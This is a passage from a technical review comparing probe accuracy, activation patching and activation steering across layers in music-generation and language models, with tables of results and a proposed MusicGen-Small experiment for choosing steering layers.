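Silberschein and colleagues used chorales by Bach, which have clear cadences, the chord sequences that end a phrase. In C major, a typical cadence goes from a G major chord to the home chord, C major. They cut each chorale off after the first chord of a cadence and had Aria continue it. They also made a second version with one note of that chord lowered by a semitone, for instance from B to B flat, which turns G major into G minor. This gave 184 pairs of prompts from major-key chorales and 91 from minor-key ones. With three random seeds per pair, they obtained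 552 and 273 pairs of continuations.

In the major chorales, the single note reduced the share of continuations that went to the home chord from 87.5% to 51.4%.

To find where this difference arises, they copied the last token's activation from the edited version into the original, one layer at a time. They counted a patch as a success if the first new note belonged only to the chord that followed the edited version, and as a failure if it belonged only to the original chord. Patching layers 0–5 had little effect, but the effect grew from around layer 6 (44% of the depth) through the later layers.

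The test itself produces some of this growth. The last token's activation after the final layer fully determines the next-token prediction, so copying it transfers the whole prediction. The start of the rise is therefore more informative than its highest point.

For the probes, Silberschein and colleagues used 3,176 activations, each from the last token of a bar. One probe predicted the mode (major or minor), and the other predicted the key from 18 options.

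| Property | Accuracy by guessing | Best accuracy | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 50% | 82.1% | 8–9 | 56–63% |
| Key | 5.6% | 65.5% | 15 | 100% |

The guessing rates are correct only if all answers are equally common, which may not be true of the chorales. Accuracy for key stayed low until about layer 10 (69%) and then rose steeply.

They then steered the major chorales with the difference between two sets of probe weights, scaled to the usual length of the activations at each layer. They steered layers 5–10 for mode and layers 11–15 for key, the layers where the probe did best for each. The targets were the relative minor and the parallel minor. For C major, the relative minor is A minor, which has the same notes but a different home chord, and the parallel minor is C minor, which has the same home note but a different scale.

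| Steering | Layers | Relative depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 81% go to the home chord |
| mode | 5–10 | 38–69% | home-chord endings fall from 110 to 58, without a clear new target |
| key, to relative minor | 11–15 | 75–100% | 32% go to the relative minor's home chord |
| key, to parallel minor | 11–15 | 75–100% | 57% go to the parallel minor's home chord |

Steering mode disrupts the cadence but spreads the endings across many chords, whereas steering key moves many of them to the chord that music theory predicts. High probe accuracy at a layer therefore does not guarantee that steering there will produce the intended change.

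These results don't show that layers 5–10 are bad for steering. The mode vector is an average over many keys, so at any layer it may not specify which minor chord should come next. Silberschein and colleagues didn't steer key at layers 5–10 or mode at layers 11–15, so their results can't separate the effect of the concept from that of depth. They also report only the coefficient with the strongest effect for each kind of steering.

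The probes help explain why steering towards the parallel minor was easier than steering towards the relative minor. The key probe often confused relative keys, such as C major and A minor, but rarely parallel ones. Merging each pair of relative keys into one answer raised accuracy to 83.4%, while merging parallel keys left it at 65.3%. Steering towards the parallel minor needed a smaller coefficient, and layer 12 alone (81% of the depth) was enough to move 76 of 118 cases to the target key. Steering towards the relative minor needed all five layers. How well a probe separates two particular keys may therefore help predict how easily steering can move the music from one to the other.

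Steering towards the parallel minor also changed the music more than steering towards the relative minor. The music's distance from Bach's chorales, measured by the Fréchet Music Distance (a version of the Fréchet distance for written notes), rose from 80 to 107 for the parallel minor and to 85 for the relative minor. For comparison, Bach's fugues are at a distance of 196 from his chorales.

### Pitch and note length in the Multitrack Music Transformer

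In *Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control*, Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between reading and steering in the Multitrack Music Transformer, another model of written notes. They computed difference-in-means vectors from 1,280 passages with high notes and 1,280 with low ones, and did the same for long and short notes.

| Property | Layer that separates the passages best | Most effective layers for steering |
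|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 11 | 10 (lower), 11 (higher) |
| Note length | 2 | 8–11 |

The best layer for steering pitch is close to the one where pitch is easiest to read, but for note length the two layers are at least six apart. Prokopiou and colleagues don't state the number of layers. If there are 12, numbered from 0, note length is easiest to read at 25% of the depth and easiest to steer at 75–100%.

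One possible reason is that the early vectors mix pitch and note length. High notes in the training music tend to be short, and the vectors for the two properties had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.81 at layer 3, compared with an average of 0.49 over the network. Good separation at layer 2 may therefore partly reflect pitch. Removing the part of the note-length vector that lies along the pitch vector would test this. At a similarity of 0.81, 59% of the vector's length would remain. Prokopiou and colleagues used this correction to steer both properties at once, which raised the success rate from 85.2% to 88.5%, but they didn't repeat the comparison of layers with it.

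They preferred to steer every layer with its own vector, which gave the best balance between control and quality. A coefficient of 2 raised the average pitch by 15.5 semitones, and a coefficient of −2 lowered it by 29. In MusicGen, Facchiano and colleagues got better results by adding one layer's vector at every layer. Because both strategies steer the whole network, neither result shows which single layer is best to steer.

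### Choosing a layer by separation

Testing every layer takes many runs, so researchers have looked for shortcuts that use only the activations from which they compute the steering vector. A common choice is the discriminability index, which measures how far apart the two sets of examples are along that vector:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each set's positions along the vector. If the means are 5 and 2 and both standard deviations are 1.5, d′ is 2.

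*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* shows that behaviours with better separation are easier to steer reliably, but this result compares behaviours rather than layers. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Predictable Steering*, applied the idea to layers and found that d′, a measure of separation, reliably identified the best layer to steer for five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B-IT. *Sweep Less, Steer More* confirms this for multiple-choice questions, where steering at the layers with the highest d′ achieves most of the best layer's gain. In open-ended writing, choosing layers by d′ works most reliably for vectors averaged over all the tokens of the training answers.

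These results are the best evidence that the layer where a concept is easiest to read can also be the best one to steer. They don't contradict the results for trained probes, because a trained probe can use any direction that separates the examples, including one that later layers don't use. The index d′, by contrast, measures separation along the same vector that the experimenter later adds to steer the model.

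Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, add a second criterion:

score = D + C

D is the share of the variation along the steering vector that comes from the difference between the two sets. C is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the differences for individual pairs of examples. A layer scores highly if the two sets are well separated and the pairs all differ in the same direction.

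Another shortcut is to look for the depth at which the vectors of neighbouring layers become similar, as they are inside a correlated block. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compares this depth with the best layer found in a full steering sweep, for the use of analogies in 14 models. In its results, the best layer came earlier in every model, by 3 to 25 layers (median 8), although the paper describes the two as close. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the best layer was 25 of 64 (41%, counting from 0), while the vectors became similar at layer 46 (73%). A block of similar vectors can therefore lie well beyond the best layer for steering.

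### Choosing a layer by the spread of individual differences

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scoring rule that can rank layers in the opposite order from separation. For each pair of examples, the method subtracts one activation from the other, after scaling every number to a common range of variation. It treats the differences as points and connects them all with the shortest possible set of lines. The layer's score is the total length of these lines.

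Suppose three pairs have the differences (2, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 2). The shortest set of lines connecting these points has lengths 1 and 2, so the score is 3. Shifting all three points by the same amount doesn't change the score. The score therefore depends on how much individual pairs deviate from the average difference. Apart from an indirect effect of the scaling, it doesn't depend on the average, which is the steering vector.

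Nguyen and colleagues prove that this rule and D respond in opposite ways when individual variation grows. If the variation between the two sets is B, the variation within them is W, and all individual deviations become σ times as large, then

D = B / (B + σ² W)

while the length of the lines is proportional to σ. With B = W = 1, doubling the deviations lowers D from 0.5 to 0.2 and doubles the length. The proof shows that the rules can disagree, but not that a greater spread makes steering more effective.

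The rules were tested on six personality traits in five models. For each rule, the table shows the average probability of the answer that fits the trait when that rule was used to choose one layer.

| Rule | All five models | Without Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% | 78.1% |
| Random layer | 76.6% | 79.8% |
| Separation only (D) | 76.5% | 80.3% |
| LayerNavigator (D + C) | 77.7% | 81.0% |
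| TopoSteer | 78.0% | 81.3% |
| TopoSteer, differences scaled to length one | 79.2% | 81.1% |

Choosing a layer by separation alone works about as well as choosing one at random, which is much less encouraging than the results for d′ in Gemma. Both versions of TopoSteer have a higher average than LayerNavigator, but the second version's clear lead comes almost entirely from one small model, Qwen2.5-3B. Without that model, the last three rules are within 0.3 percentage points of each other.

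The version of TopoSteer that did best fits the theory least well, because it scales the individual differences to length one. This removes their size, which is the information Nguyen and colleagues argue LayerNavigator misses. The rule then gives higher scores to layers where the differences disagree more in direction, while LayerNavigator gives higher scores to layers where they agree. In one test with Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, LayerNavigator selected layers 21–23, around 60% of the depth, and reached 51.6%. TopoSteer selected layers 33–35, near the output, and reached 84.9%.

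### A different layer for each prompt

All the rules so far choose one layer, or one set of layers, for every prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, tested whether the best layer depends on the prompt. They used 13 behaviours and measured the effect of steering as the slope of

log p(matching answer) − log p(other answer)

against the steering coefficient. In Llama 2 7B, the best layer for a prompt was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer, or 12% of the depth. In Qwen1.5-14B, it was 6.5 layers away (16%). Using each prompt's own best layer would increase the average slope by 55% and 86%, respectively.

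Those are upper limits, because finding a prompt's best layer requires testing every layer on that prompt and knowing the right answer. Gadgil and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the layer from an embedding of the prompt. Steering at the predicted layer increased the slope by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen compared with the best fixed layer.

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, extended the method to several layers at once. They used Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B, which have 32 layers each, and tested all 4,960 combinations of three layers for every prompt. Steering each layer separately and choosing the three with the largest effects worked nearly as well as this full search. They then trained a small network to predict the ranking of layers from the prompt.

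| Source | Model | Measure | Best fixed choice | Predicted for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgil and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | slope, one layer | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| Gadgil and colleagues | Qwen1.5-14B | slope, one layer | 1.49 | 1.68 |
| Nelwan and Wicaksono | Llama 3 8B | gain in percentage points, three layers | 22.6 | 26.3 |
| Nelwan and Wicaksono | Aya Expanse 8B | gain in percentage points, three layers | 13.4 | 13.8 |

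Much of the advantage may come from knowing whether "yes" or "no" is the answer that fits the trait, since the second study's questions all have yes-or-no answers. Nelwan and Wicaksono tested this with two fixed sets of layers, one for each case, and a classifier to predict which case applied. At three layers, the full ranking beat this simpler method in only 4 of 12 tests with Llama and none of 12 with Aya. The prompt does matter beyond the answer, because the best layers for one prompt worked better than those borrowed from another prompt with the same answer, but the predictor captures little of this effect.

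They also found that the most effective layers lie in a middle band where the steering vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. Steering at different layers in such a band can often give almost the same result, in which case the exact position of the "best" layer means little.

### What a probe curve can support

When accuracy at reading a concept rises at some layer, it makes sense to compute steering vectors from that layer onwards, because a simple direction for the concept seems to exist there. The layer where accuracy peaks is a much weaker guide to where to add the vector. A concept can stay readable after the layers that would act on it, as in MusicGen-Large, where Singh and colleagues found the clearest labels but the fewest steerable directions near the output. Consistent differences in activations can also appear after the layers that most influence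 the concept in the output, as AUSteer's choice of layers for piano in Ace-Step suggests.

A concept can also be steerable when its accuracy is low, and accuracy curves for different concepts are hard to compare. In Aria, accuracy was higher for mode than for key, but steering key gave the more controlled result.

A probe curve is therefore most useful for narrowing down which layers to test. Measuring d′ along the steering vector requires no extra runs and should be more relevant than the accuracy of a freely trained probe, but neither measure replaces a steering test.

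### Reading, patching and steering in one model

No experiment on an audio generator has compared all three tests at every layer with the same concepts and prompts. MusicGen-Small would be a practical choice for this experiment because it has only 24 layers. Tempo, piano versus violin, and the note C versus F sharp would be suitable concepts because earlier results suggest that they may peak at different depths. Each can be measured in the finished sound, without a probe from inside the model.

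The experimenter would write matched pairs of prompts and divide them into three sets, one for computing vectors and training probes, one for choosing layers and one for the final test. The steps would be:

1. **Reading.** Record the activations while the model generates music, average them over four seconds, and measure linear probe accuracy and d′ at each layer. Train the same probes on random labels as a control.
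2. **Patching.** Run the model with both prompts of a pair, but give both runs the same codec tokens at every step, so that only the prompt differs. Replace one layer's activation in the slow run with the one from the fast run, choose the next tokens from the result, and pass them to both runs.
3. **Steering.** Add each layer's own vector at that layer, scaled to 5%, 10% or 20% of the average activation length. Use random vectors of the same size as a control.

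In the second step, replacing the full activation at the last layer always transfers the whole prediction, as in Aria. The experimenter should therefore also test what the layer itself contributes by replacing only the update it adds to the residual stream.

With 50 prompts and two directions per concept, steering takes

24 layers × 3 strengths × 2 directions × 50 prompts × 3 concepts = 21,600 clips

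and the random vectors add another 3,600. A second sweep could vary the source and target layers separately.

The main result would be how much an experimenter loses by trusting the probe:

loss = effect at the best steering layer − effect at the layer with the best probe

Both layers should be chosen using the second set of prompts and both effects measured on the third, and the comparison should use clips with equal loss of sound quality. Suppose steering changes the tempo by 40 beats per minute at the best layer, 25 at the layer with the best probe and 35 at layer 12, the middle layer. Choosing the layer by probe would then give a change 15 beats per minute smaller than the best one, and choosing the middle layer would work better. If this gap were close to zero for all three concepts, probe curves would be good enough for choosing layers in this model.
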